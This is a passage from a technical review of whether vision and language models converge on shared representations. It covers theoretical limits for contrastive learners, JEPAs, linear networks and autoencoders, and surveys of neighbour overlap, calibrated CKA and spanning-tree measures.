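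Now suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ have the same caption. This shared caption has probability $0.33 + 0.34 = 0.67$, and it occurs with the caption for $z_3$ with probability $0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07$. The PMI of the two captions is $\ln(0.07/(0.67 \times 0.33)) \approx -1.15$.

| Pair | Joint probability | Expected by chance | PMI from pictures | PMI from captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1, z_1$ | 0.20 | 0.1089 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
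| $z_2, z_2$ | 0.20 | 0.1156 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| $z_3, z_3$ | 0.26 | 0.1089 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| $z_1, z_2$ | 0.10 | 0.1122 | −0.12 | 0.29 |
| $z_1, z_3$ | 0.03 | 0.1089 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| $z_2, z_3$ | 0.04 | 0.1122 | −1.03 | −1.15 |

The caption model has one value where the picture model has two, −1.29 and −1.03. In the limit, the picture model places $z_1$ and $z_2$ about 1.18 apart, and the caption model places them at the same point. Even perfect, unlimited training would not close this gap, because the two models have different limits. Real captions leave out a great deal, and measurements in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) indicate that this lowers agreement between vision and language models in practice.

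The proof also requires that the PMI values, after a constant is added to each, be the inner products of some set of vectors. In the three-event world, no set of vectors has the PMI values from pictures as its inner products unless we add a constant of about 0.34 or more to every entry. Training with 60% genuine pairs adds $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, which is enough, while training with an even split adds 0, which is too little. InfoNCE, another common contrastive loss, does not fix the constant.

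Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant exists if the world is smooth enough, roughly when the PMI values of different events lie close together compared with how strongly each event co-occurs with itself. The three-event world fails this condition by a wide margin but still has a suitable constant, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The vectors may need as many entries as there are events, and the real world has far more events than any network has neurons.

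Huh and colleagues also tested the idea on colours. They computed PMI from how often colours appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and compared the resulting layout with those of 20 colour words in two language encoders. Both kinds of layout roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive colours. One encoder was trained by prediction rather than contrast, so the resemblance extends a little beyond the class of models in the proof. Colours are a favourable case, though, because pictures and text both contain a lot of information about which colours go together.

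### The limit of paired views

Balestriero and LeCun prove a similar result for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to give matching vectors to two related views, such as two captions of one photograph. An extra constraint prevents the network from giving every input the same vector. In the case they solve completely, this constraint requires every entry of the vector to have mean 0 and variance 1, and different entries to be uncorrelated.

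The limit then depends on how often training pairs two states of the world. If $\pi(z,z')$ is the probability of pairing $z$ with $z'$, and $p(z)$ is the probability of $z$, the relevant table is

$$K_\pi(z,z') = \frac{\pi(z,z')}{\sqrt{p(z)\,p(z')}}.$$

A JEPA with $k$ entries per vector learns this table's $k$ leading eigenvectors, excluding one that carries no information. An eigenvector is a direction that the table only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If the $k$-th eigenvalue differs from the next one, the solution is unique up to rotation. Separate JEPAs for images and text then reach the same representation, up to rotation, if their training pairs connect the same states equally often.

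If every training pair shows two views of exactly the same state, every eigenvalue is 1, and there is no gap unless the vectors have almost as many entries as the world has states. Any representation that satisfies the constraint then matches the paired views perfectly, so nothing makes two models learn the same one. The reply *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* is named for such pairs. A useful limit requires pairs that also connect different but related states.

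If the two models' pairings differ, Balestriero and LeCun bound the typical distance between their vectors, after the best rotation, by

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2k}}{\delta}\,\|K_{\pi_1} - K_{\pi_2}\|,$$

where $\delta$ is the gap for one of the models and the norm measures the mismatch between the tables. With $k = 1$, a gap of 0.1 and a mismatch of 0.01, the bound is about 0.28, compared with a typical vector length of 1. In 300 randomly generated small worlds, the actual distance was never more than 18% of the bound. A slight difference in pairing therefore moves the limits only slightly apart when the gap is wide, but a narrow gap offers little protection.

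The theorem does not cover ordinary language models. Balestriero and LeCun show that next-token prediction, the task of guessing the next piece of a text, determines a model's vectors at best up to an invertible linear map. Two ideal language models trained on the same text could therefore still differ by a stretch, which can change their neighbour overlap.

### A limit selected by stochastic gradient descent

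Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, find a common limit among models whose training task leaves them free to stretch. Their model is the embedded deep linear network,

$$f(x) = M^O W_D \cdots W_1 M^I x,$$

where training adjusts the matrices $W_1, \dots, W_D$. The matrices $M^I$ and $M^O$ are fixed and invertible, and stand for the parts of a larger architecture before and after this block. Two such networks may differ in depth, in width and in their fixed matrices. They also receive different views of the same data, $Z_A x$ and $Z_B x$, where $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are invertible. Both learn to predict the same labels, which are a linear function of $x$ plus random noise.

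Most networks that reach the minimum error have different internal representations. Inserting an invertible matrix after one layer and its inverse before the next changes the representation in between but not the network's output. If the error were all that mattered, two networks could therefore reach the minimum with very different representations.

Training adds a further influence. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, adjusts the weights in small steps, using a random sample of the data each time. To a first approximation, taking finite steps with noisy samples amounts to minimising

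$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla \ell\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the error on one example, $\nabla\ell$ is its gradient with respect to the weights, and $\eta$ is the step size. Among all solutions with the lowest error, the second term selects those with the smallest gradients. Ziyin and Chuang call this an entropic force, by analogy with physics.

A small example shows the effect. Let the input have two independent coordinates of equal variance, and let two-layer networks learn to reproduce both, with equal noise in the labels. Network A sees $(x_1, x_2)$. Network B sees $(x_1, 3x_2)$ but has the same labels. Consider solutions in which the hidden layer is $(a x_1, b x_2)$ and the next layer undoes the scaling. The error is the same for every nonzero $a$ and $b$. For network A, the gradient term is proportional to

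$$a^2 + \frac{1}{a^2} + b^2 + \frac{1}{b^2},$$

which is smallest at $a = b = 1$. For network B, the term is proportional to $2(a^2 + b^2) + 10(1/a^2 + 1/b^2)$, which is smallest at $a = b \approx 1.5$. The two hidden layers have the same shape and differ only in overall size, even though B's inputs were stretched threefold in one direction.

The theorem is called perfect because it covers every pair of layers. For any layer $i$ of network A and any layer $j$ of network B, there is a constant $c$ such that

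$$c\,\langle h_A^i(x), h_A^i(x')\rangle = \langle h_B^j(x), h_B^j(x')\rangle$$

for all inputs $x$ and $x'$, with each network receiving its own view of them. CKA is then exactly 1. Even an early layer of one network matches a late layer of the other. Real language models look different, since their layers match best at similar depths. Matching across depths is possible in the linear network because its middle layers only rotate the representation.

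Ziyin and Chuang prove that, for vanishingly small $\eta$, the minima of the approximate objective have this property. They do not prove that SGD always reaches such a minimum, though they cite experiments in which deep linear networks aligned. They also list several ways the result can fail.

| Change | Why the match fails |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | The penalty on large weights makes the hidden layers depend on each network's view of the data |
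| Infinitely small steps without sampling noise | The gradient term disappears, so the result depends on the starting weights |
| Different invertible transformations of the labels | The hidden layers depend on the form of the labels |
| Stopping at a saddle point, where the error is flat but not at its minimum | The network has learned only part of the target function |
| Features that only one network receives | The features enter its representation if the labels depend on them |
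| A solution where the error surface curves very steeply | SGD becomes unstable before it gets there |
| Prediction errors that depend on the input | The proof needs the remaining error to be independent of the input |

Weight decay is a standard part of training, and Huh and colleagues list it as a source of the simplicity that should make models converge. In this model, it makes the two networks' representations differ. If weight decay replaces the gradient term in the example, network A's hidden layer is still $(x_1, x_2)$, but network B's becomes $(x_1, 1.73\,x_2)$. Consider three inputs that network A represents as (0, 0), (1.5, 0) and (0, 1). The nearest neighbour of the first input is the third in network A but the second in network B, where the third is now 1.73 away. So a preference for small weights need not favour the same representation in networks that receive different data.

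The theorem's sensitivity to labels also limits what it can explain. Vision and language models have different prediction targets as well as different inputs, and in the linear network a reversible change to the labels is enough to alter the limit. Ziyin and Chuang note that experiments have not yet confirmed this effect.

Their theorem also shows that convergence can occur without the three pressures. Both networks perform a single task, and all the competing solutions compute the same function with the same capacity, so none of the pressures favors one solution over another. The agreement comes from the training method. If something similar happens in real networks, changing the training method could weaken their agreement even if the world they represent stayed the same.

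### A limit for each kind of model

These proofs establish exact common limits, each for one class of models under particular conditions. For contrastive learners, each observation must correspond to exactly one event, and the network must be able to express the PMI table. JEPAs must have matching training pairs and a gap between eigenvalues. Embedded linear networks must share their labels and train without weight decay.

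A limit shared within one class of models need not extend to another. For example, a contrastive learner and two JEPAs could all train on pairs from the three-event world, without the ambiguous captions. In the limit, the contrastive learner places $z_2$ about 1.6 times as far from $z_3$ as from $z_1$. This ratio is about 14 for a JEPA with one entry per vector and exactly 1 for a JEPA with two. All three models have perfect information about the same world, and each would fully match a copy of itself trained on another lossless kind of data. Their distances still differ from one another because the limit depends partly on the objective and the number of entries per vector.

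## Theory: how training can leave models apart

Some models stay different however much data they train on. Shi and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of model. In a linear autoencoder, many solutions are equally good, and the starting weights influence which one a run reaches. In a small contrastive model, each objective has a single best solution, but that solution can differ between objectives.

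Both results concern reliable agreement, meaning that nearly all pairs of independent runs pass a stated test. The test is obstructed if too many pairs fail however much data they have. Another change, such as a new training method, may still remove the obstruction. Shi and colleagues' experiments set the levels at 90% for reliable agreement and 80% for unreliable agreement, with a margin for chance. Of 96 pairs, at least 92 had to pass for agreement to count as reliable, and no more than 69 for it to count as unreliable.

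### Many equally good solutions

An autoencoder compresses its input into a shorter vector and then reconstructs the input from that vector. In the linear version, a matrix $E$ encodes and a matrix $W$ decodes, so the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = WEx$ and the representation is $Ex$. The decoder can undo any stretch of the representation, so two models can have the same reconstruction error even if their representations are stretched differently.

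Consider a single direction in the data, with one encoder weight $e$ and one decoder weight $w$. Perfect reconstruction requires only that $we = 1$, so $e = 1$ and $w = 1$ will do, and so will $e = 2$ and $w = 0.5$. Gradient flow is an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise. It changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{de}{dt} = 2s\,w(1 - we), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = 2s\,e(1 - we),$$

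where $s$ is the variance of the data in that direction. It follows that $e^2$ and $w^2$ always change at the same rate, $4s\,ew(1-we)$. Their difference, $\lambda = e^2 - w^2$, therefore keeps its starting value throughout training. At the end $w = 1/e$, so $e^2 - 1/e^2 = \lambda$, and the positive solution for $e^2$ is

$$f(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda + \sqrt{\lambda^2 + 4}}{2}.$$

This is the factor by which the encoder multiplies squared distances along the direction.

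A run that starts at $e = 1.25$ and $w = 0.25$ has $\lambda = 1.5$ and ends with a factor of 2, while a run that starts with the two weights swapped has $\lambda = -1.5$ and ends with a factor of 0.5. Both reconstruct the data perfectly, but the squared distance between two inputs along this direction is four times as large in the first run as in the second. More data would not remove this difference, because the data enter only through $s$, which affects how fast the weights move but not where they stop.

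This difference would not affect CKA or neighbour overlap if it were the same factor in every direction, but with independent random starts it almost never is. Suppose run A multiplies squared distances by 2 along one direction and by 0.5 along another, and run B does the reverse. One input lies at the origin, a second at distance 1 along the first direction, and a third at distance 1.5 along the second. The second and third inputs are then at squared distances of 2 and 1.125 from the origin in run A, and 0.5 and 4.5 in run B, so the input nearest the origin is the third in run A and the second in run B. If the data vary equally and independently in both directions, the CKA between the runs is only 0.47.

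For a full autoencoder, gradient flow preserves the matrix $EE^\top - W^\top W$, whose eigenvalues are the values of $\lambda$. The starting weights therefore fix the sizes of the stretches, but not which directions of the data are stretched by each amount. Shi and colleagues prove that two runs with independent random starts almost surely end with a CKA below 1. They also bound the probability that CKA comes within $\varepsilon$ of 1. This bound goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does and doesn't depend on the training data, so when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, no amount of data makes agreement that close reliable.

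Changing the training procedure can remove the obstruction. If the decoder has to be the transpose of the encoder (tied weights), then $w = e$ and the factor is 1 in every direction. Weight decay of strength $a$ gives a factor of $1 - a/s$ for a direction with variance $s$, if $a < s$. With $a = 0.075$, directions with variances of 4 and 1.5 get factors of 0.981 and 0.950, whatever the starting weights.

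Two autoencoder runs on the same data have the same optimum under weight decay, so weight decay can erase differences that come from their starting weights. It had the opposite effect in the linear networks that Ziyin and Chuang studied, because those networks received differently stretched views of the data. Weight decay can therefore also preserve or create differences that come from the data.

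Even without weight decay, all optimal solutions for the autoencoders encode the same set of directions and differ only in how they stretch and rotate them. A test unaffected by invertible linear maps would therefore show agreement between runs once the sample is large enough.

Shi and colleagues checked these predictions with autoencoders that compress 16 numbers into 4. They compared pairs of runs on 256 test inputs and required a CKA of at least 0.99, or a neighbour overlap of at least 0.95 for the ten nearest neighbours. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs passed either test at any of three sample sizes, and none of 500 pairs passed in the infinite-data limit. With weight decay, tied weights or very small starting weights, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples onwards.

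The gap between the gradient-descent runs was moderate, but more data didn't narrow it. At 65,536 examples, the average neighbour overlap was 0.72 and the average CKA was 0.85. Neither average changed by as much as 0.001 when the researchers gave runs with the same starting weights unlimited data. One part of the prediction failed when the average gap in CKA at 65,536 examples fell just outside the 95% interval from the 500 unlimited-data pairs. This failure means little, because the researchers had estimated in their plan that the check would pass only 46% of the time even if the true averages were equal.

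Real training takes finite steps, usually on random batches of data, so it doesn't preserve $\lambda$ exactly. In gradient descent with very small steps, the largest stretching factor was typically 4.66 times the smallest, close to the predicted 4.67. This ratio fell to 1.19 with stochastic gradient descent and 1.54 with Adam, another common training method. With both methods, the stretching was still too uneven for agreement on neighbours or CKA to become reliable at any sample size.

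### Different objectives, different distances

The other theorem concerns contrastive learners, the kind of model for which Huh and colleagues proved a common limit. The world consists of a finite set of items with true similarities $K(x,x')$, where every item has similarity 1 with itself. Training pairs item $x$ with item $x'$ with a probability proportional to

$$P(x')\,e^{K(x,x')/t},$$

where $P(x')$ is how common $x'$ is. The temperature $t$ controls how strongly the pairing favours similar items. The theorem assumes that the constant that turns these values into probabilities is the same for every $x$.

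One learner uses the InfoNCE loss, and the other uses the spectral contrastive loss. The InfoNCE learner fits its similarities to the logarithm of the ratio between how often two items occur together and how often they would by chance. This recovers $K$ when every vector has length 1. The spectral learner fits its inner products to the ratio itself, so its similarities are $e^{(K-1)/t}$ after we rescale its vectors to length 1.

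For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $D = 2 - 2K$. The InfoNCE learner therefore has squared distance $D$ where the spectral learner has

$$2\left(1 - e^{-D/(2t)}\right).$$

With $t = 0.5$, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become about 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. Their order is the same, but the largest is 4 times the smallest for one learner and 2.2 times for the other, so no rescaling can make the two sets match. If these are the distances among three inputs, the CKA between the two layouts is about 0.97.

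The mismatch can be much larger. As $t$ approaches 0, the spectral learner places all inputs at nearly equal distances from each other. CKA then approaches $\sqrt{r/(m-1)}$, where $m$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the effective number of directions in which the InfoNCE learner's representations vary. With 1,001 inputs and 10 such directions, CKA approaches 0.1, even though every input has the same neighbour list in both limits.

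Shi and colleagues prove that, if no two distances tie, the learners come to agree reliably on the order of all distances, and therefore on every neighbour list, as their samples grow. But they cannot reliably agree on the distances themselves to within any tolerance below a fixed positive level. Training both learners with the same objective removes this obstacle. Lowering only the temperature of the InfoNCE objective does not create it, because that multiplies all squared distances by the same factor.

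In the limit of unlimited data, the InfoNCE learner matches the idealised learner of Huh and colleagues, so the common set of distances they derived can depend on which contrastive objective the models use. The theorem may also explain the pattern that Gröger and colleagues reported, in which models share neighbours but not global geometry. Two models could learn the same relations but express them on differently curved scales.

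To test the theorem, Shi and colleagues computed the best solutions for finite samples, using a world of 256 items. They first checked whether the two learners put the 28 distances among eight chosen items in the same order. None of 96 pairs did with up to 268 million examples, but 94 did with 17 billion, close to the predicted sample size. This takes so much data because small errors can swap two nearly equal distances. With about a trillion examples, the mismatch in rescaled distances had settled at its predicted value, and all 96 pairs still failed the test for matching distances. Every pair passed once the comparison allowed for a nonlinear transformation that preserves order. All nine main predictions held, but two secondary predictions about the size of the mismatch in neighbours and in another measure of structure failed.

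Distances between dissimilar items also take longer to learn, because such items seldom occur together. With $t = 0.5$ and equally common items, the upper bound on how much an example reveals about a pair is 4.5 times as high at a squared distance of 0.5 as at 2. Models trained on limited data might therefore disagree on long distances even if they have the same limit. Unlike the disagreement between objectives, this disagreement would disappear with more data.

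### Whether there is an endpoint depends on the criterion

Two models can share an endpoint on one criterion but not on another. The table shows which comparisons give full agreement as data grow without limit, assuming no distances tie.

| Models compared | Same neighbour lists? | Same distances, up to overall scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Two autoencoders, gradient flow | No, in the experiments | No |
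| Two autoencoders, weight decay or tied weights | Yes | Yes |
| Two contrastive learners, same objective | Yes | Yes |
| Two contrastive learners, InfoNCE and spectral | Yes | No |

For the last pair, if $d$ is 1 minus neighbour overlap, the gap goes to zero and the endpoint reading is correct. If $d$ is 1 minus CKA, the gap levels off above zero and only the tendency reading can be correct. The result also depends on the tolerance. In the example with three inputs, nearly every pair will eventually pass a test that requires a CKA of 0.95, but nearly every pair will fail one that requires 0.99. Unless the claim includes a criterion specified beforehand, someone could therefore keep defending the endpoint reading after each failure by choosing a weaker criterion.

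Gröger and colleagues argue that the Platonic hypothesis implies their own because matching distances guarantee matching neighbours. This holds when the distances match exactly, but it can fail when models only approach one another. Suppose two inputs are exactly equally far from a third. Two runs may both approach the correct distances, but small remaining errors will decide which input each run places nearer. Shi and colleagues prove that in the simplest case of this kind, the runs agree on the order only half the time, however large the sample. A single tie would have little effect on average neighbour overlap, but it would mean that the runs never reliably pass a test that requires identical neighbour lists.

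### Tests on trained networks

Shi and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-5m, a collection of several million small images. Each classifier has a layer of nine numbers that feeds into a final linear map, so the classifier has the same freedom to stretch as the autoencoder. They measured how much this layer differed between runs. They based their tolerances on how much the outputs differed between pilot runs, and tested 96 pairs for each training method.

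With weight decay and 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs passed every test, as predicted. Without weight decay, only 65 passed the test on rescaled distances, too few for agreement to count as reliable, though a tolerance about 5% larger would have been enough. At 25,000 images, no pair passed under any training method, because the tolerances came from pilot runs on 100,000 images. A second experiment with new runs therefore used separate tolerances for each training method and sample size. All 96 pairs trained with weight decay then passed the tests on neighbours and rescaled distances at both sizes.

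Other predictions failed. Shi and colleagues had predicted that agreement on neighbours would be unreliable without weight decay, but all 96 pairs passed at 250,000 images. The test had to be very lenient, accepting an overlap as low as 0.16, because even the outputs of separately trained classifiers shared only about 19% of their ten nearest neighbours. The stretching changed average neighbour overlap by no more than 0.0002, so nearly all the disagreement on neighbours came from differences in what the networks had learned. The theorem doesn't cover such differences because it assumes the runs reach equally good solutions to the same simple problem.

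Small starting weights also worked less well than predicted. Only 82 of 96 pairs passed the distance test at 250,000 images, compared with all 96 under weight decay. The classifiers were trained with momentum, which carries part of the previous steps into each new one. The imbalance between the weights on either side of the layer grew about 700-fold, whereas it would have stayed small under gradient flow. With ordinary starting weights, the imbalance grew ninefold, and its final form had almost no relation to its initial one.

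In the second experiment, the researchers trained this part of some networks with a close approximation to gradient flow. The starting imbalance then lasted and made the layers differ more, as the theorem suggests. But it affected rescaled distances only about a fifth as much as the imbalance created by momentum did. The researchers also predicted that under gradient flow, starting with small or perfectly balanced weights would make agreement on distances reliable. At 250,000 images, 93 of 96 pairs passed with small weights but only 35 with balanced ones. At 25,000 images, 8 passed with small weights and 20 with balanced ones.

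The results also suggest that random differences in stretching are not the main cause of the extra mismatch in rescaled distances in ordinary training. With momentum and 250,000 images, 71% of it would remain even if every run stretched the layer in the same way, since a shared stretch can magnify differences already present in the outputs. Weight decay also removes the mismatch that comes from a shared stretch, so the fact that it works does not show that runs would have stretched the layer very differently without it.

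The prediction about objectives failed more clearly. After training on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs of InfoNCE and spectral networks disagreed even on neighbours. A nonlinear adjustment that preserved the order of the distances removed a median of only 15% of the mismatch left by a linear adjustment. In a control case where the theorem's formula held exactly, the same procedure removed all of the remaining mismatch. The prediction that the training data would determine how well networks agree on pairs that rarely occur together also failed.

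These networks fell well outside the theorem's assumptions. Each training pair consisted of two altered versions of one image, and neither version was paired with anything else. For InfoNCE, this rules out the kind of single best solution the theorem requires. The spectral training also broke down until the researchers restricted the length of its vectors. The experiment therefore does not refute the theorem, but it leaves no evidence from trained networks that two objectives lead to the same order of distances.

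Existing models did not show the predicted bend either. Across 136 pairs of vision and language models, an order-preserving curve explained at most about 0.1% of the typical mismatch beyond what a linear adjustment explained. But these models also differ in their data and kind of input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

The theorems disprove the general claim that enough data will bring any two successful models to the same distances, but they don't show how far apart large models will remain. The obstruction from starting weights may matter little in practice, since weight decay is standard in training. Differences in objective are harder to dismiss because vision and language models are often trained on different objectives, but the evidence so far does not support the particular distortion that the theorem describes.

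## Surveys of trained models: whether similarity rises with scale

The endpoint and tendency readings both predict that similarity rises along some path, at least while models are still far apart. Researchers usually test this by giving the same inputs to trained models of different sizes and abilities and checking whether the stronger ones agree more. Those who have tested largely the same set of models do not dispute that neighbour overlap rises with capability, but they disagree about whether similarity beyond neighbour lists also rises.

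### The original finding

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another. Of these, 49 had the same small design, ResNet-18, and each was trained on a different image dataset. Another 11 had a larger design, ResNet-50, and one more ResNet-50 was untrained, with random weights. The remaining 17 were vision transformers, ranging in size from tiny to giant. Many of the image datasets contained synthetic images.

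To measure competence, the researchers trained probes on each model's representations for 19 image classification tasks. They counted a task as solved if a model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78 models. They then grouped the models by competence and computed neighbour overlap within each group, using 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved more tasks had more neighbours in common. The paper suggests that strong models all resemble one another, while weak models differ in their own ways.

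The groups probably differ in more than competence, though. Small networks trained on synthetic images are likely to be weak, and each learned from a different collection. Large transformers are likely to be strong, and they share an architecture. The strong models may therefore be alike partly because their developers built them in similar ways.

The better-known result concerns vision and language models. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision transformers and the captions to language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA), and computed neighbour overlap with $k = 10$. They measured a language model's ability by how few bits it needed to encode each byte of web text. Overlap with the vision models rose roughly linearly with this ability, and better vision models overlapped more with the language models. CLIP models had higher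 overlap than the other vision models, but their overlap fell after further training on image classification.

The highest score was about 0.16, which means that the two models in the best-matched pair shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Chance would produce about 0.1 shared neighbours, and full agreement would produce ten.

The result also depended on how they extracted and compared the representations. They averaged a language model's vectors over all the tokens (pieces of text) in a caption, because the last token's vector alone gave no strong signal. They did not know which layers would match, so they compared every pair of layers across the two models and kept the highest score. CKA showed only a very weak trend in their early tests, even among models of the same kind. When they restricted a CKA-like score to each input's nearest neighbours, the trend was clear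 for small neighbourhoods and faded as the neighbourhoods grew, so from the start the evidence for a rise was mostly about close neighbours.

Across a wider set of language models, those that aligned better with the vision model DINOv2 also did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Alignment and ability might both reflect a better model of the world, or larger models might simply score higher on every measure.

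### Why wider and deeper networks score higher

Some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues identify two causes. Larger models have wider layers, and they also have more layers to search for the best match.

Width matters for scores such as CKA that use the whole kernel. In a space with many more directions than there are inputs, random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another. Each model's kernel then has large entries on the diagonal, where an input meets itself, and entries near zero elsewhere. Two such tables look alike whatever the models have learned. For two independent representations of width $d$, made of random noise with equal spread in every direction, the linear CKA on $n$ inputs is approximately

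$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 inputs, the chance score is 0.16 for a width of 192, 0.5 for a width of 1,024, and 0.89 for a width of 8,192. These widths span roughly the range in the comparison of vision and language models. Real representations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance scores are lower, but the problem is the same.

Width also inflates the similarity score of models whose representations do share a signal. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for two noisy representations with a common signal and a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever the true similarity. For instance, if the true similarity is 0.25, the measured CKA is about 0.63 when the width equals the number of inputs.

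Deeper networks have more chances to get a high similarity score by luck, because the search for the best layer pair covers more pairs. Two networks with 10 layers each have 100 pairs, and two with about 32 layers each have about 1,000. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of 100 would be on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 would be 3.2 above it. The true effect is smaller because scores from adjacent layers resemble each other.

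### Calibration by shuffling

To remove both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, so that a picture's vector lines up with the vector for some unrelated caption. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, recompute the scores for all layer pairs, and keep the highest, exactly as in the original analysis. After a few hundred shuffles they set a threshold $c$, which unrelated inputs would exceed at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

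$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - c}{1 - c},\, 0\right),$$

where $s$ is the original score. Perfect agreement still scores 1, and anything at or below the threshold scores 0.

Each shuffle must repeat the search for the best-matching pair of layers. In a test on pure noise, the maximum similarity rose as researchers increased the number of layers from 2 to 128, even when they calibrated each layer pair separately before taking the maximum. Only calibrating the maximum itself removed the increase.

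Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of vision and language models, pairing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, for 204 pairs. For each score, they computed the correlation between the language models' capability ranking and their alignment with the vision models.

| Score | Model pairs | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
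| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k = 10$ | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k = 100$ | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Unbiased CKA removes most of the effect of width by leaving out the diagonal of the kernel. Procrustes rotates one model's vectors to match the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch.

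These results are the basis for the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Aristotle's discussion of relations in the *Categories*. A test on videos and their descriptions gave a similar pattern. Neighbour overlap rose with the language model's ability, but only for the two larger video model sizes, and calibrated CKA showed no trend.

All 204 pairs of vision and language models scored above chance on calibrated CKA as well as on neighbour overlap, which suggests that the models share some global structure. Calibration weakened the evidence that they share more of it as they grow, though the correlation for linear CKA was still 0.45.

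The stability of neighbour overlap is also less impressive than it looks, because calibration could hardly have removed the trend. The chance level is $k/(n-1)$ for every pair of layers and models, so the threshold is nearly constant, and subtracting a constant and rescaling cannot change a correlation. For $k = 10$ and 1,024 inputs, a rough calculation puts the threshold near 0.013, so a raw score of 0.16 becomes about 0.15. Calibration does confirm that width and depth did not produce the trend in neighbour overlap.

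A correlation also measures how consistently a score rises, not how steeply, so a score that rose steadily with scale from 0.30 to only 0.32 could have a correlation close to 1. This may be why Huh and colleagues called the CKA trend very weak while Gröger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 before calibration.

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models agree on how far apart neighbours are, using a version of CKA that gives less weight to pairs of inputs that are farther apart. At the most local setting, most model pairs did no better than chance, and the researchers conclude that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the exact distances. However, the test may have missed agreement on distances that other tests could find, because this setting may leave very little to compare. It gives two vectors 0.5 apart a weight of about 0.000004, so if even the nearest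 neighbours are that far apart, both kernels are close to zero off the diagonal. Raw scores near 1 at this setting fit that explanation.

### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to contrasting neighbour overlap with CKA because the two measures differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. If one rises with capability and the other doesn't, either difference could be the reason. Separating the two requires a global score that ignores exact distances and a local score that depends on them.

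For the global score, You and colleagues use minimum spanning trees. To build one, start with all inputs unconnected and go through the pairs from closest to farthest. Connect a pair whenever no chain of existing connections already joins its two members. With $n$ inputs, this produces a tree of $n-1$ edges that links everything. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the sets of edges for two models, their overlap is

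$$\frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{n-1}.$$

After a random shuffle, the expected overlap is $2/n$, or about 0.002 for 1,024 inputs. The tree is global in that it must connect every input. If the inputs form two distant clusters, each input's nearest neighbours may all lie within its own cluster, but the tree must include an edge between the clusters.

Using the same 1,024 image–caption pairs and the same calibration, You and colleagues found that tree overlap rises with capability much as neighbour overlap does. Larger language models generally scored higher within each family, and larger vision models tended to as well. Across the 204 model pairs, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. These results suggest that more capable models are more alike in which items they represent as related, at both the neighbour and tree scales.

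To bring distances back in, they kept the neighbours or edges that two models share but gave each one a weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log(d_A/d_B)|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the two models' distances for that pair of inputs, after rescaling each model to a common unit. A smaller $\tau$ demands closer agreement. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at $\tau = 1$, 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$ and less than 0.0001 at $\tau = 0.01$.

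| Strictness | Share of neighbour overlap that remains | Share of tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau = 1$ | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| $\tau = 0.1$ | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| $\tau = 0.01$ | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Any mismatch in distance makes the scores fall as $\tau$ shrinks, so the fall is expected. The neighbour figures are close to those we would see if the mismatches followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.16 on the logarithmic scale, a typical difference of about 17%. This estimate is rough because the scores also depend on calibration and the choice of layers. But it suggests that models that share a neighbour place it at broadly similar distances, and that the near-zero scores come from requiring agreement to within about 1%.

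More importantly, the rise with capability also weakens as $\tau$ shrinks, at both scales and for both language and vision models. You et al. confirmed this with rank correlations within model families, which do not depend on the overall size of the scores. Noise could explain part of the weakening. If two models share a tenth of their 1,023 tree edges, the score at $\tau = 0.01$ is based on the equivalent of about six edges, and random variation in so few edges would make a ranking less reliable. But noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the neighbour score is based on about ten times as many relations and its trend weakened too.

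A comparison of 143 pairs of video and language models showed the same pattern, as did a different distance measure that accounts for how the vectors vary around each input. Both results support the view that the trend depends more on which inputs are related than on whether the comparison covers nearby or distant inputs.

### What the spanning trees measure

Shi and colleagues question whether tree overlap is good evidence about global structure. If no distances tie, every minimum spanning tree contains the edge from each input to its nearest neighbour. The tree can be built by adding edges from shortest to longest and skipping any that would form a loop. An input's nearest-neighbour edge is its shortest, so it is considered before the input has any other connections and is always added. These edges make up at least half of any tree.

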